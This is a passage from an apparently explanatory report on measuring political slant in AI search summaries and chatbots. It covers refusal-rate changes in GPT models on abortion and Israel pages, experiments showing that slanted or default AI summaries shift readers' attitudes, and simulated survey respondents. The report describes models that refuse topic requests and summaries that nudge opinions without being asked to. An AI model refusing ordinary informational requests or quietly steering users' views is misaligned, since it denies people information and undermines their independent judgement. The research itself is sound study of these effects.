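To detect a change, an auditor first has to know how much an engine's score normally varies from day to day. Suppose an engine's answers about the 20 mph limit have an average lean of 0.10 over 30 days, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between days. The next day's score is 0.28, which is 3.6 standard deviations above the average. A common rule is to flag scores more than three standard deviations from the average, which would happen by chance only about once a year. The auditor has to calculate the standard deviation from the daily scores, because if it came from the thousands of answers within each day, ordinary daily variation would keep setting off the alarm.

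A cumulative sum detects small, lasting changes faster than the three-deviation rule. If an update raised the lean by only one standard deviation, to 0.15, that rule would take more than a month on average to detect it. With a cumulative sum, the auditor takes the number of standard deviations by which each day's score exceeds its old average, subtracts a half and adds the result to a running total, which never falls below zero. The total stays near zero while the lean is unchanged, but after the update it would grow by about half a point a day, so an alarm set at five would sound after about ten days.

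Monitoring many subjects brings back the multiple-testing problem. AI Watchman tracks 52 categories on five systems, which makes 260 lines on its charts. If an alarm went off whenever a line moved three standard deviations from its average, about half of all rounds would produce at least one false alarm even if nothing had changed. The remedy is to check each alarm against new data before treating it as a real change.

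Dai and colleagues repeated requests to test whether refusals on abortion pages were due to chance. In the week of 2 September 2025, GPT-5's refusal rate on these pages rose from 0 to 20 per cent, or two pages. A week later GPT-4.1's rate rose to 30 per cent. The researchers then sent GPT-4.1 its newly refused page, "Abortion", another 100 times. It refused openly 88 times and evaded the request the other 12 times. It never refused a page on an unrelated subject, "Skilled worker", in 100 attempts, so it had not started refusing everything.

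The repeats measured the refusal rate only after the rise, because nobody could go back to August and ask the question 100 times. If the rate of open refusal had been 88 per cent all along, a single earlier attempt would have had a 12 per cent chance of avoiding a refusal, and the chance that two attempts would both avoid one would have been only about 1 per cent. The researchers' conclusion that refusals "did likely increase" therefore seems fair. The monitor's regular rounds can also miss frequent refusals because they include each question only once. They had recorded no refusal from GPT-4.1 for the page "Anti-abortion movements", which it refused 75 times out of 100 in the repeats.

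The other widely reported change has less support. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 per cent. Each topic has at most ten pages, so the rise is at most four more refusals. Pages on the same subject are probably close to the same refusal threshold set by a model's safety training, so a small change could affect all of them together.

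### Why the date of a change does not reveal its cause

Refusals about Israel increased during ceasefire negotiations over Gaza, and refusals about abortion increased as Texas legislators debated and passed a bill on abortion medication. Dai and colleagues speculate that OpenAI may have responded to outside pressure. Metaxa and Engler also write that the data cannot prove a cause.

The coincidence is weak evidence because, with 52 categories, an auditor who searches the headlines after a rise in refusals will usually find a story that fits. The evidence would be more convincing if the auditor predicted beforehand which events should cause refusals, then checked whether similar events happen just as often without a rise.

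Other explanations fit the same dates. GPT-5 cited "detailed medical instructions or dosages" when it refused, which could result from a stricter rule on medical content unrelated to Texas. Metaxa and Engler report that GPT-5's rate returned to its usual level a week later, so the change may equally have been a short test or a fault. In the Israel case, neither GPT-5 nor OpenAI's separate moderation filter changed along with GPT-4.1, which makes a company-wide policy less likely but does not rule out a trial on one model.

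Comparisons can rule out some causes of a change in answers. If the answers of a model without web access change, new web pages can't be the cause. If one company's models change and its competitors' don't, the auditor's program is less likely to be the cause, provided that it treats them all alike. If answers about arithmetic change as well, the company has probably updated the whole model. But outsiders can't tell whether a company retrained a model, edited its hidden instructions or adjusted a filter when all three would produce the same answers.

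## Testing whether summaries change readers' opinions

An audit can show that an engine's answers lean one way, but not whether the lean changes anyone's mind. To test that, researchers randomly assign people to read different texts and then compare the groups' opinions. Random assignment matters because people who choose to read AI summaries may already hold different opinions from people who scroll past them.

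### Choices that decide what an experiment can show

Suppose researchers want to know whether an engine's summary affects support for the 20 mph limit. They recruit 800 adults, give the summary to half of them, and ask all 800 to rate the proposal from 1 to 7. If the readers average 4.3, the others average 4.0 and the standard deviation is 1.5, the effect size is d = 0.2.

The meaning of that number depends on what the other 400 people read. If they read nothing, the summary may have changed opinions just by telling people about a proposal they had never heard of, and a fair summary might have done the same. If they read the town's leaflet, the number shows the summary's effect relative to the leaflet's, so any slant in the leaflet affects it too. If they read the same summary with the opponents' sentence first, only the order can explain the difference.

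The researchers also have to decide where the slant comes from. They can tell a model to write a one-sided summary (prompted slant), or use whatever the engine writes when nobody asks for a lean, which may contain default slant. Prompted slant shows what a slanted summary could do to readers. Default slant shows what ordinary answers do, but it is usually subtler, so the experiment needs more people. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect at the 5 per cent significance level, a comparison of two groups needs roughly

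people per group = 16 ÷ d²

An effect of 0.25 takes about 250 people per group, and an effect of 0.14 takes about 800.

Asking for opinions both before and after reading reduces the number of participants needed, because it removes much of the variation between people. In the experiments for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), every participant filled in the same three-question attitude scale before and after contact with the AI. If the two sets of answers correlate at 0.8, a study needs about 36 per cent as many people as one that asks only afterwards. But the first set of questions reveals what the experiment is about, so some participants may repeat their earlier answer to seem consistent, and others may give the answer they think the researchers want.

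Experiments on obscure topics tend to produce clearer results because readers have no existing opinion to defend. In the New Haven experiments, the viewers who knew most about politics changed their priorities least. An experiment on the speed limit would therefore probably find a larger effect among people who live 500 miles away than among residents who have argued about it for a year, although only the residents will vote on it.

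Which outcome to measure depends on the theory. Agenda-setting predicts a change in how important people think road safety is, while framing predicts a change in what they think the vote is about and perhaps in which side they take. Researchers can also ask people what they intend to do or observe what they do. An average of several questions is more reliable than one question, so the same change in opinion will usually produce a larger d on a longer scale.

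Most experiments measure the outcome within minutes. If an effect of 0.14 faded by half in a week, detecting what remained would take about 3,300 people per group, not counting those who did not return for the second survey.

### Epstein's experiments on search results and answer boxes

Researchers were running such experiments before AI summaries existed. In 2015 the psychologist Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported that biased search rankings could shift the voting preferences of undecided voters by 20 per cent or more, which they called the search engine manipulation effect. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments on direct answers, given either in a box at the top of the search results or by a voice assistant. The box is the closest predecessor of an AI Overview. The 1,736 American participants read basic information about two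 candidates for prime minister of Australia, answered questions about their voting preferences, and then received the direct answers.

Using an Australian election ensured that participants started out undecided, but it also meant that they had little knowledge, and no campaign, party loyalty or friends, to counter the bias. The experiments are better evidence of how far an answer can move someone with no opinion than of how far it moves voters in their own election. The researchers also introduced the bias themselves, so the results don't show that any search engine favours a candidate.

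The best-known figures from this work are easy to misread. Epstein has often said that biased results can shift as many as 80 per cent of voters in some demographic groups. *Watching the watchers*, by the computer scientist Katharina Zweig, criticises how he and many newspapers have presented the figures. The measure is the increase in the number of people choosing the favoured candidate, divided by the number who chose that candidate at the start. If 100 undecided voters split 50 to 50 and 60 of them then choose the favoured candidate, the measure is 20 per cent, although only ten people changed sides. In a group where ten out of 100 chose the candidate at first, eight converts would give 80 per cent.

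*Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, a close replication by Epstein's group, repeats another claim from 2015. In an experiment with more than 2,000 Americans, the 8.6 per cent who recognised the bias in the results shifted further towards the favoured candidate than the rest. Noticing the bias may not protect people from it. But the researchers could not randomly assign people to notice it, and those who did may have read the results more closely, which would have exposed them to more bias.

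### Mock search pages about four health topics

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiment on AI summaries in search results, reported in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. In April 2025 they recruited 2,004 American adults, matched to the population on age, sex and political affiliation. Each person saw a mock results page on raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. The page had 12 results in random order. Four stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral. The web addresses were invented so that familiar names could not influence readers.

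For about 1,600 participants, the page also included a summary labelled as an AI Overview, at the top or in the middle. GPT-4o wrote the summaries, about 100 words each, with instructions to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. It used only the headlines and snippets on the page, so the 396 people in the control group had access to the same information. This partly answers the objection that experiments on emphasis framing change the facts along with the emphasis.

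It only partly answers the objection, because few people read every search result. Participants spent about as long on pages with a summary as on pages without one. The researchers take this as a sign of equal attention, but it also suggests that people who read the summary read less of everything else. The summary may have replaced some of the opposing results for them.

Afterwards, participants rated the practice on three six-point scales (bad to good, harmful to beneficial, foolish to wise), which the researchers averaged into an attitude score. Participants also answered one question about how likely they were to do it, for example to drink raw milk, and one about a policy, such as restricting its sale. In the results below, a positive d means a shift in favour of the practice.

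| Comparison | Attitude | Intention | Policy support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit summary or no summary | 0.25 (p < 0.001) | 0.09 (p = 0.15) | 0.04 (p = 0.49) |
| Harm summary or no summary | −0.27 (p < 0.001) | −0.21 (p = 0.001) | −0.23 (p < 0.001) |
| Benefit summary at top or in middle | 0.10 (p = 0.16) | 0.08 (p = 0.29) | −0.02 (p = 0.82) |
| Harm summary at top or in middle | −0.17 (p = 0.03) | −0.11 (p = 0.29) | −0.07 (p = 0.63) |

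The attitude results are the most reliable. An effect of 0.25 means that the average reader of a benefit summary had a more favourable attitude than about 60 per cent of the control group. With no effect, the figure would be 50 per cent. The harm summaries moved people about as far the other way, so the slant must have mattered, not just the presence of a summary.

Xu and colleagues report that summaries also shifted intentions and policy support, but benefit summaries alone did not significantly shift either. The claim rests on a joint test of whether the benefit, harm and control groups differ at all, which can be significant when only one kind of summary works. These results don't prove that harm summaries are more persuasive than benefit summaries, because the difference between them was not significant for any of the three outcomes. The sample is large enough to suggest that any effect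 of benefit summaries on policy support was below about 0.16, but not that it was zero. Attitudes may also have moved more than the other outcomes partly because the researchers measured them with three questions instead of one.

Putting the summary at the top of the page strengthened its effect on attitudes but had no significant effect on intentions or policy support. The effect of position on attitudes was significant on its own only for harm summaries.

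Benefit summaries had larger effects on people who were less familiar with the topic and on people who trusted AI more. For each extra point of trust on a six-point scale, the effect on attitudes grew by 0.25 points, compared with an average effect of 0.38. The paper reports 24 tests of whether familiarity or trust changed a summary's effect, covering both kinds of summary, all three outcomes, and both the presence and position of the summary. Six have p-values below 0.05, and four of those, all for benefit summaries, would remain significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. These four still need some caution because participants rated their familiarity and trust after seeing the page, and a persuasive summary could have made them feel better informed or more trusting.

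The average effect also includes people who never read the summary. The researchers asked only people who had noticed and read it how useful it was. Judging from the statistics for that question, about 1,209 people answered, or three-quarters of those who saw a page with a summary. If the summary didn't affect the rest, its effect on readers' attitudes was closer to a third of a standard deviation. Those readers found the harm summaries more useful than the benefit summaries but trusted both equally.

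The experiment differed from ordinary searching in several ways. Participants did not choose the topic or type a question, they could not click on the results, and the median participant finished the whole study in under five minutes. Xu and colleagues have since run a study with clickable results. The slant was also extreme. A summary about raw milk that mentions allergy prevention and probiotics but not infection would have moved people further than one that also mentioned infection but gave the benefits a little more space.

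### AI accounts of history compared with Wikipedia

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) included summaries with no requested slant. Its 1,912 American participants read about two events that few Americans know much about: the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and the Third World Liberation Front protests of 1968, in which students demanded courses on the histories of people of colour.

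Each person read both accounts in one of four versions. One version came from Wikipedia, and GPT-4o wrote the other three, which were all factually accurate. For the default version, the researchers told the model only that it was a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, they gave it survey answers on political issues that a liberal or a conservative would give, and it wrote from that point of view. After each account, participants answered questions on related current issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to promote social justice.

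| Version | Average opinion (1 = extremely conservative, 5 = extremely liberal) | Effect compared with Wikipedia (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative AI | 3.36 | −0.13 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | none |
| Default AI | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| Liberal AI | 3.67 | 0.28 |

All three differences from Wikipedia were statistically significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The liberal version moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by similar amounts, between 0.18 and 0.21 points. The conservative version had a significant effect only on conservatives (−0.17), and a Bayesian analysis gave strong evidence that it did not move liberals.

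The default summaries are the most relevant to ordinary use, but their effect is the least certain. When Shu and colleagues divided participants by ideology, the default summaries had no significant effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives, and a Bayesian analysis gave moderate support for no effect in each group. These results don't fit well with the effect found across all participants, because summaries that had no effect on any of the three groups could not have had one on everyone combined.

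One explanation is that the groups were too small. About 480 people read each version, so if the three ideological groups were similar in size, each had roughly 160 readers per version. With groups that small, the study would miss a true effect of 0.14 about three times in four. Another is that, by chance, more liberals read the default version than read Wikipedia. The overall comparison did not adjust for ideology, so an imbalance would have looked like an effect of the text. The overall difference is likely between almost zero and about 0.19 points on the five-point scale.

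The difference may also come from clearer writing rather than slant. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) reports what appears to be the same experiment, run in spring 2024, but measures how many facts people remembered. Readers of the AI accounts answered more questions correctly than readers of Wikipedia (d = 0.48), and the AI accounts had shorter sentences and scored better on readability. Someone who understands an account of a strike more clearly may become more sympathetic to strikers even if the account is no more favourable to them. Comparing the liberal and conservative versions avoids this problem, since GPT-4o wrote both. The gap between them was 0.31 points, or about 0.4 standard deviations.

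Every reader in a group also saw the same two texts. With nearly 2,000 participants, the study could estimate precisely how those texts affected opinions, but two texts per group are too few to establish how GPT-4o's summaries affect opinions in general. Shu and colleagues tried to address this by generating accounts of other events, including anti-union protests and race riots against Black Americans, and found that the default versions tended to use a liberal framing. The tendency persisted when they dropped the instruction to act as a historian. These tests add evidence about how the model writes, but the researchers measured readers' opinions only about the two original events.

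### How far the evidence on default slant goes

Xu and colleagues had every summary written to take a side, so their experiment provides no evidence on default slant. It does show that a one-sided summary can move attitudes even when the page also contains opposing results. Shu and colleagues found that accurate but deliberately slanted accounts can move opinions by similar amounts. These two experiments, which used different subjects and comparison texts, support the claim that a deliberately slanted summary can influence readers. The only evidence that ordinary summaries influence readers without anyone intending it is one effect of 0.14, from two texts by one model.

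The default result is more likely to be out of date. GPT-4o is far behind the models in use at the end of 2026, and developers have since worked on political even-handedness, so a current engine might describe the Seattle strike differently. Results about prompted slant should hold for longer, because the slant comes from the instructions and readers' reactions to a one-sided text probably change slowly. An obvious next experiment would be to collect an engine's real answers to 50 or 100 political questions, show each participant a few of them, and treat both the questions and the participants as samples.

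A little related evidence comes from voice conversations. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports that people who talked to a model about feminism moved towards the view that feminism has not gone far enough, even when the model had no instruction to persuade them. Models instructed to argue that feminism has gone too far were less effective and resorted to hedging. The conservative history summaries also had a weak effect, and both papers suggest that a model is less convincing when it goes against its default lean. But a conversation is a different treatment from a summary because the model can answer objections. Deliberate persuasion in conversation can produce much larger changes. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), answers before and after the conversation differed by an average of 0.84 standard deviations.

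### Other things that summaries change

Experiments that measure outcomes other than opinion help explain how summaries work. Karell and colleagues found the same advantage in recall (d = 0.48) in a smaller study that compared an AI account of the Seattle strike with a blog post by experts. In that study, they gave the model the test questions and answers so that its account would cover them, which may have helped it. In the larger study, they wrote questions that readers could answer from any version. Readers remembered about as much whether or not they knew AI had written the text, and political slant did not reduce recall. A slanted summary can therefore teach correct facts efficiently while also moving opinions, and a quiz on the facts would not reveal the slant. Both studies tested memory immediately after reading.

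A summary that appears balanced can also affect opinions. Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026), in *Narratives and Perspectives*, showed 144 people simulated online discussions of political topics with two kinds of AI summary. One gave the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed, and it moved people towards the majority view more than the comments alone did. The other described the arguments in prose. In polarised discussions, it made the debate look more balanced than it was, and readers changed their opinions less. An experiment that measures only movement towards a summary's stance could miss this kind of effect, where the summary weakens the influence of the material it describes.

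Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026), in *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, ran two experiments on simulated social media. People who saw AI summaries wrote better comments but took part less in the discussions. Their comments were also closer in meaning to the summaries. This looks like agenda-setting on a small scale, because the summaries influenced which points people raised, but it doesn't show whether people changed sides.

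*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested Amazon's AI summaries of product reviews on 278 people and found that negative summaries changed opinions of a product more than positive ones did, although the purchase experiment described earlier found a large effect from positive summaries. Participants said they preferred reviews by other users but often underestimated how much the AI summaries had influenced them. Asking people whether a summary influenced them is therefore a poor substitute for measuring their opinions.

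#### Rewritten news and null results

Some experiments have found little or no effect. For *When AI Rewrites the News* (2026), Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues at the University of Delaware used GPT and Grok to rewrite a news article about emergency managers who feared they could no longer rely on FEMA, the US disaster agency. The four versions combined a neutral or highly emotional tone with balanced or one-sided coverage. Forty-five people read each version, and another 45 read the original.

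Readers' ratings of the article's bias, trustworthiness and balance barely differed between versions. On a seven-point scale of how imbalanced the arguments seemed, the one-sided neutral version scored 5.42, the balanced neutral version 5.27 and the original 5.33. Readers apparently did not notice that a version had dropped the opposing view, which fits the idea that omissions are hard to detect from the text alone. Readers' emotions differed more. Disgust rose from 2.62 on a five-point scale for the original to 3.36 for the two emotional versions, and anxiety rose from 2.84 to 3.53 for the emotional one-sided version.

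These null results are weak evidence of no effect. With 45 people per version, the study could reliably detect only medium-sized effects. Participants also rated the original article fairly high on bias, imbalance and trustworthiness, and reported feeling quite happy (3.47 out of 5) about a story on disasters and missing help. People who click through a survey without reading would give answers like these. The researchers discarded 115 of the 225 written responses as unusable, including some that AI had clearly generated, but kept the same people's ratings. They also did not measure opinions about FEMA, so the experiment can't show whether the slant changed anyone's view of the issue.

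In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) showed 179 Republicans ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal news channel. In some of the headlines, a language model had replaced emotive words with milder synonyms. The change had no effect on how trustworthy the headlines seemed, whether they seemed to tell the whole story, or how willing people were to consider the view. In a second experiment, the model reframed the issue itself, which raised conservatives' ratings on all three measures without putting liberals off.

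This suggests that the choice of frame matters more than loaded vocabulary, which is useful for auditors to know because vocabulary is much easier to count. But wording could still affect opinions. Feroz and Kunst measured trust in headlines, and their readers already distrusted the outlet. An AI summary has no familiar partisan brand to put readers on guard, so a loaded word in it might affect them differently.

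None of these experiments reports whether a summary made people think an issue was more important. Researchers could test this by repeating the New Haven experiments, replacing the newscasts with an engine's answers about the big issues in an election.

### Simulated readers

Experiments on people are slow, and detecting small effects requires thousands of participants. Some researchers have therefore tried replacing the participants with language models. They give a model a profile, such as a conservative man of 40, show it the text and ask it to answer the survey as that person would. An auditor could test every summary in a large sample this way overnight.

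Feroz and Kunst also ran both experiments on simulated readers, using six OpenAI models with profiles that matched the human participants. In the first experiment, all six models predicted that milder words would make conservatives more receptive, but the milder words had no effect on real conservatives. In the second, the models usually got the direction right but overstated some of the effects. Three wrongly predicted that liberals would react badly, and all six wrongly predicted the strongest effects among people who identified most with their political side. An auditor who relied on agreement between the models would have been confident in wrong conclusions. That agreement was weak evidence anyway, because one company made all six models.

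Simulated readers also overreact to news frames. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) compared them with people in an earlier experiment on news about crime, terrorism, health care and economic stimulus. The frames moved people's opinions by 0.10 standard deviations on average. Simulated readers based on the Qwen model, with ordinary demographic profiles, moved by 0.64. A better way of building the profiles reduced this to between 0.39 and 0.48, still about four to five times the human effect. The simulated and human effects had a correlation of 0.85 across frames and outcomes, so the simulations were better at predicting which frames would have more effect than at predicting how large the effects would be.

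The exaggeration is serious because AI summaries have small effects. An auditor who found a simulated effect of 0.4 could not tell whether real readers' opinions would shift by 0.1 or not at all. Dividing every simulated effect by four would not fix this, because the size of the error varies between models and studies.

Errors in the models' starting opinions are less damaging in principle, because an error that is the same in the group that reads the summary and the group that doesn't cancels out when the auditor subtracts one group's result from the other's. But a model that gets people's starting opinions wrong may also misjudge how they will react, since people with firm opinions change their minds less. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found that simulated answers to 27 survey questions differed from real averages by about 0.4 standard deviations, and by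 more on immigration than on moral questions.

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, tested whether models could simulate how individual people's opinions change. They asked 391 people in Britain for their opinions on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs before and after showing them three Reddit comments on each subject. Six models then simulated each participant. Given participants' real starting opinions, five of the six models showed no systematic lean in either direction. Without those opinions, every model failed, and adding demographic and personality details did not reliably help.

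Even with the real starting opinions, the average error for an individual ranged from 0.64 points (Gemini 3 Flash) to 0.90 points (Llama 3.3 70B) on a five-point scale. People often kept their original opinion, and those who changed it sometimes moved a long way. The models changed their answers more often but by smaller amounts, and they chose the neutral position too often. This could help explain why simulations exaggerate average effects. If a text shifts nearly every simulated reader slightly in the same direction, the average moves more than it does among real people, who mostly keep their opinions.

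Simulations are more useful for deciding what to test. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) found that simulated participants often got the direction of an effect right, which can help researchers screen treatments before recruiting people. Combining simulations with a small human sample sometimes improved the estimates, but on average estimates from the human sample alone were more accurate. An auditor with 500 summaries and a budget for testing 20 could use a model to pick some of the 20, but should choose the rest at random because Feroz and Kunst's results show that models can be wrong about which changes matter to readers.

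## Estimating the effect on the public as a whole

Participants in an experiment read a summary because researchers show it to them. In ordinary life, people may never search for the subject, may get no summary when they do, or may scroll past it. Those who read it may soon forget it or hear the opposite from a neighbour. To estimate an effect on public opinion, researchers have to quantify each of these factors.

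### From 0.14 standard deviations to one point in a poll

Suppose, for illustration, that half of a country's adults support a 20 mph limit and that an engine's summaries favour the limit. Suppose also that the summaries shift readers' opinions by 0.14 standard deviations, the effect Shu and colleagues found for AI accounts of history with no requested slant. If opinions follow a bell curve and everyone above the midpoint supports the limit, this shift moves another 5.6 per cent of readers past the midpoint. If a fifth of the public reads such a summary, national support rises by about 1.1 points (0.2 × 5.6). If half the effect fades before the vote, about 0.6 points remain.

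Every input is uncertain. The likely range for the effect Shu and colleagues measured runs from almost zero to nearly twice their estimate, so the national shift could be anything up to about 2 percentage points, before allowing for any fading over time. The shift also depends on how much support there is to begin with. If support started at 10 per cent, the same effect would win over only 2.7 per cent of readers, because fewer people would be close to changing sides.

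The exposure figure also has to match the experiment. Xu and colleagues' averages include people who saw a summary on the mock search page and ignored it, so the multiplier for their effect is the share of the public that sees summaries. Shu and colleagues gave everyone a text to read, so the multiplier for theirs is the smaller share that reads summaries.

A shift of 1.1 points could decide a close referendum, but ordinary polls would miss it. Two polls would need about 33,000 people each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Steady poll numbers are therefore no evidence that summaries have no effect.

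### Who sees the summaries, and on what subjects

A persuasive message has little effect on the public if few people see it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen et al., 2025) compared conversations with a persuasive chatbot to campaign-style videos and an unrelated video. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* reports that the difficulty of getting people to engage with political chatbots substantially limits their real-world impact. AI Overviews don't have this problem, because they appear in searches that people were making anyway.

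The newest exposure figures come from *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026), which reports a Pew Research Center survey of 24 to 30 August 2026. In the survey, 77 per cent of US adults said they come across AI summaries in search results at least sometimes, and 59 per cent said they see them often or extremely often, up from 45 per cent a year earlier. Pew surveyed 5,166 members of a panel that it recruits by randomly sampling home addresses. Such a panel represents the public better than a sample of volunteers. But people can only report the summaries they notice, and 9 per cent weren't sure how often they saw them. Eddy writes that the rise may reflect more summaries, more noticing or both.

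The newsletter Plainspoke (2026) reports that, in the same survey, 76 per cent of adults under 30 see summaries often, compared with 33 per cent of those aged 65 and over. Older Americans are more likely to vote, so the effect on an election would probably be smaller than the effect on the adult population.

Fewer people read the summaries than see them. In February 2026, 60 per cent of US adults said they ever read them and 30 per cent said they didn't, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* (2026).

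The subject of the search limits exposure further. About seven in ten US adults get news from search engines at least sometimes, according to Wang and Reed's *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (2026), but only 7.5 per cent of the political searches in Xu and colleagues' audit produced an overview. XYZ's *When chatbots become political advisers* cites a London School of Economics study in which 24.6 per cent of Britons got political information from AI Overviews and 20.3 per cent used chatbots to look for it. The share that reads a summary about any one policy must be smaller, so the one-fifth assumed in the worked example is probably too high.

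Chatbots are still a minor source of news. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15 per cent of US adults in Pew's August survey said they get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9 per cent in 2025. In the same survey, 65 per cent said they never do, and 1 per cent said they prefer chatbots to other news sources. For now, a slant in search summaries would reach many more people than the same slant in a chatbot.

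Xu and colleagues' results for benefit summaries suggested that trust may affect how far a summary shifts readers' views. Plainspoke reports that 58 per cent of Americans who have seen AI summaries have at least some trust in them, up from 53 per cent in 2025. Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* reports that only 6 per cent trusted the summaries a lot in the 2025 survey, and that Republicans and Democrats gave nearly identical answers.

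*Only 28% Of Americans Trust AI Search* (Jarboe, 2026) reports a much lower figure from the polling company YouGov, which ranked the United States last of 19 markets. Pew asked only people who had seen summaries and counted "some" trust, which probably explains part of the gap. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that half of those who encounter AI search answers in six countries trust them. Many said they check answers on health and politics elsewhere.

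### What people do after seeing a summary

Surveys are a poor guide to whether people open the sources. In the Reuters Institute's survey, a third of people said they consistently click through to the links, but browsing records suggest that far fewer do. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) followed 900 US adults who had agreed to install tracking software. In March 2025 they made 91,121 visits to Google search pages. On pages with an overview, they clicked on a cited source in about 1 per cent of visits. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8 per cent of visits to those pages, compared with 15 per cent on pages without an overview. They also ended their browsing session more often on pages with an overview (26 per cent of visits, against 16 per cent on pages without one).

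The researchers recorded the search pages on 10 and 11 April, weeks after some of the searches, so they may have misjudged which searches had shown an overview. They also counted only the first three cited links. A larger problem is that overviews tend to appear for longer searches and questions, which may need fewer clicks even without an overview. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they don't claim that overviews caused it.

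In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) tested the causal effect of the summaries by removing them for some people. They recruited 1,065 Americans between 7 and 27 January 2026 and had them install a Chrome extension for two weeks. The extension left Google unchanged for 396 people. For another 374, it removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. More than 95 per cent of people in both groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

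Overviews were due to appear in about 42 per cent of searches. In those searches, people who saw them made an average of 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, 38 per cent fewer than the 0.61 made by people whose overviews the extension had removed. The share of these searches with no outside click was 72 per cent with overviews and 54 per cent with them removed. In searches that would not have produced an overview, the two groups behaved alike, as expected if the extension was the only difference.

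The whole effect came from overviews at the top of the page, which made up more than 80 per cent of all overviews. But Google decides where each overview goes, so the searches with overviews further down the page may have been different kinds of searches. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen put the fall in clicks at 39.8 per cent and report that links inside the overviews produced about 8 per cent of all clicks.

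The extension worked only on desktop computers, and the participants were fairly active web users from a paid survey site. Both groups were equally satisfied with search. The published results cover clicks, searching and satisfaction but not political opinions, so the experiment shows how overviews change what people read but doesn't measure their effect on beliefs.

Even without an AI overview, more than half of these searches ended without a visit to an outside site. Overviews raised that share by 18 percentage points, so they replaced a visit in roughly one search in five. The pages people would have visited may also have been slanted, so an estimate of the effect on the public should count only the difference between the summary and what people would otherwise have read.

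A third group of 295 people went straight to Google's conversational AI Mode for every search. Those who stayed clicked through to publishers far less than the control group, but many dropped out or installed other extensions to avoid AI Mode, so Agarwal and Sen treat that result as exploratory.

### Fading effects and competing messages

Dennis Chong and James Druckman did much of the best-known work on how framing works outside one-off experiments. *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007) tested competing frames on two issues, managing urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally. Competition changed the influence of frames but did not eliminate it, and a frame's quality mattered more than how often people encountered it. Two strong opposing frames tended to leave people in the middle.

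Chong and Druckman's *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010) put days or weeks between competing messages. Most people then gave more weight to the latest message, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who had thought carefully about the first message held on to their opinions better.

Both findings imply that a single summary usually has less effect on the public than an experiment suggests. The timing of searches may reverse this. If a resident looks up the speed limit on the evening before the vote, the summary may be the last message they read, and its effect may have little time to fade. People who search out of interest may also think harder about the answer than paid participants do. Xu and colleagues and Shu and colleagues both measured opinions straight after people read the texts, so the assumption that half the effect fades is a guess.

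One could object that a person who reads only one summary meets no competing frame. The click data give this some support. Morning Consult's *Americans Can't Look Away From AI Summaries* (2025) reports that, in an August 2025 poll, about one US adult in ten said they consulted only the summary and did not scroll further.

But people who don't click may still read the headlines below the summary, and they bring what they have heard elsewhere. Xu and colleagues' experiment suggests that headlines offer only weak protection against the summary's framing. The reply is most convincing for obscure subjects, such as a town's ballot measure that the local paper has barely covered. A voter will see many other frames for a presidential candidate before and after the search. A summary can also present competing frames if it treats both sides fairly.

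### Whether small effects add up

Daniel Karell, the senior author of the history experiment, says in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* that the effects are modest "but could compound" if somebody often uses chatbots for factual information. His team measured opinions after one sitting, so its results can't show whether the effects compound. A simple model shows what would have to be true for them to do so.

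Suppose each summary moves a reader by d, and a share r of the accumulated effect survives until the next summary on the same subject. After n summaries, the total effect is

d × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)

The total never exceeds d ÷ (1 − r), however many summaries the person reads. The table uses d = 0.14 and invented values of r.

| Share that survives until the next summary | After 1 summary | After 5 | After 20 | Upper limit |
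|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.14 | 0.57 | 1.23 | 1.40 |

If half the effect fades between summaries, repetition can at most double it. Repetition produces large changes only when the effect fades slowly, and the bottom row isn't believable because the model assumes that the twentieth summary is as persuasive as the first. A reader who has already seen an argument learns little from seeing it again, and Chong and Druckman's finding that quality matters more than frequency also suggests that repetition has diminishing returns.

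For their effects to add up, the summaries also have to lean the same way. Reading about strikes, vaccines and lawn weeds won't have a cumulative effect on any one opinion unless the answers share a political lean. Default slant might be consistent enough for this, but there is little evidence that it changes readers' opinions at all.

The effects of AI-written answers may compound as people read more of them, but this is untested. It is most plausible for people who return to one subject often. Researchers could test it by showing people one, five or twenty real answers on a subject over several weeks, then measuring their opinions a month after the last one. If opinions had moved no further in the group that read twenty answers than in the group that read five, that would be evidence against compounding.

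### One agenda or many

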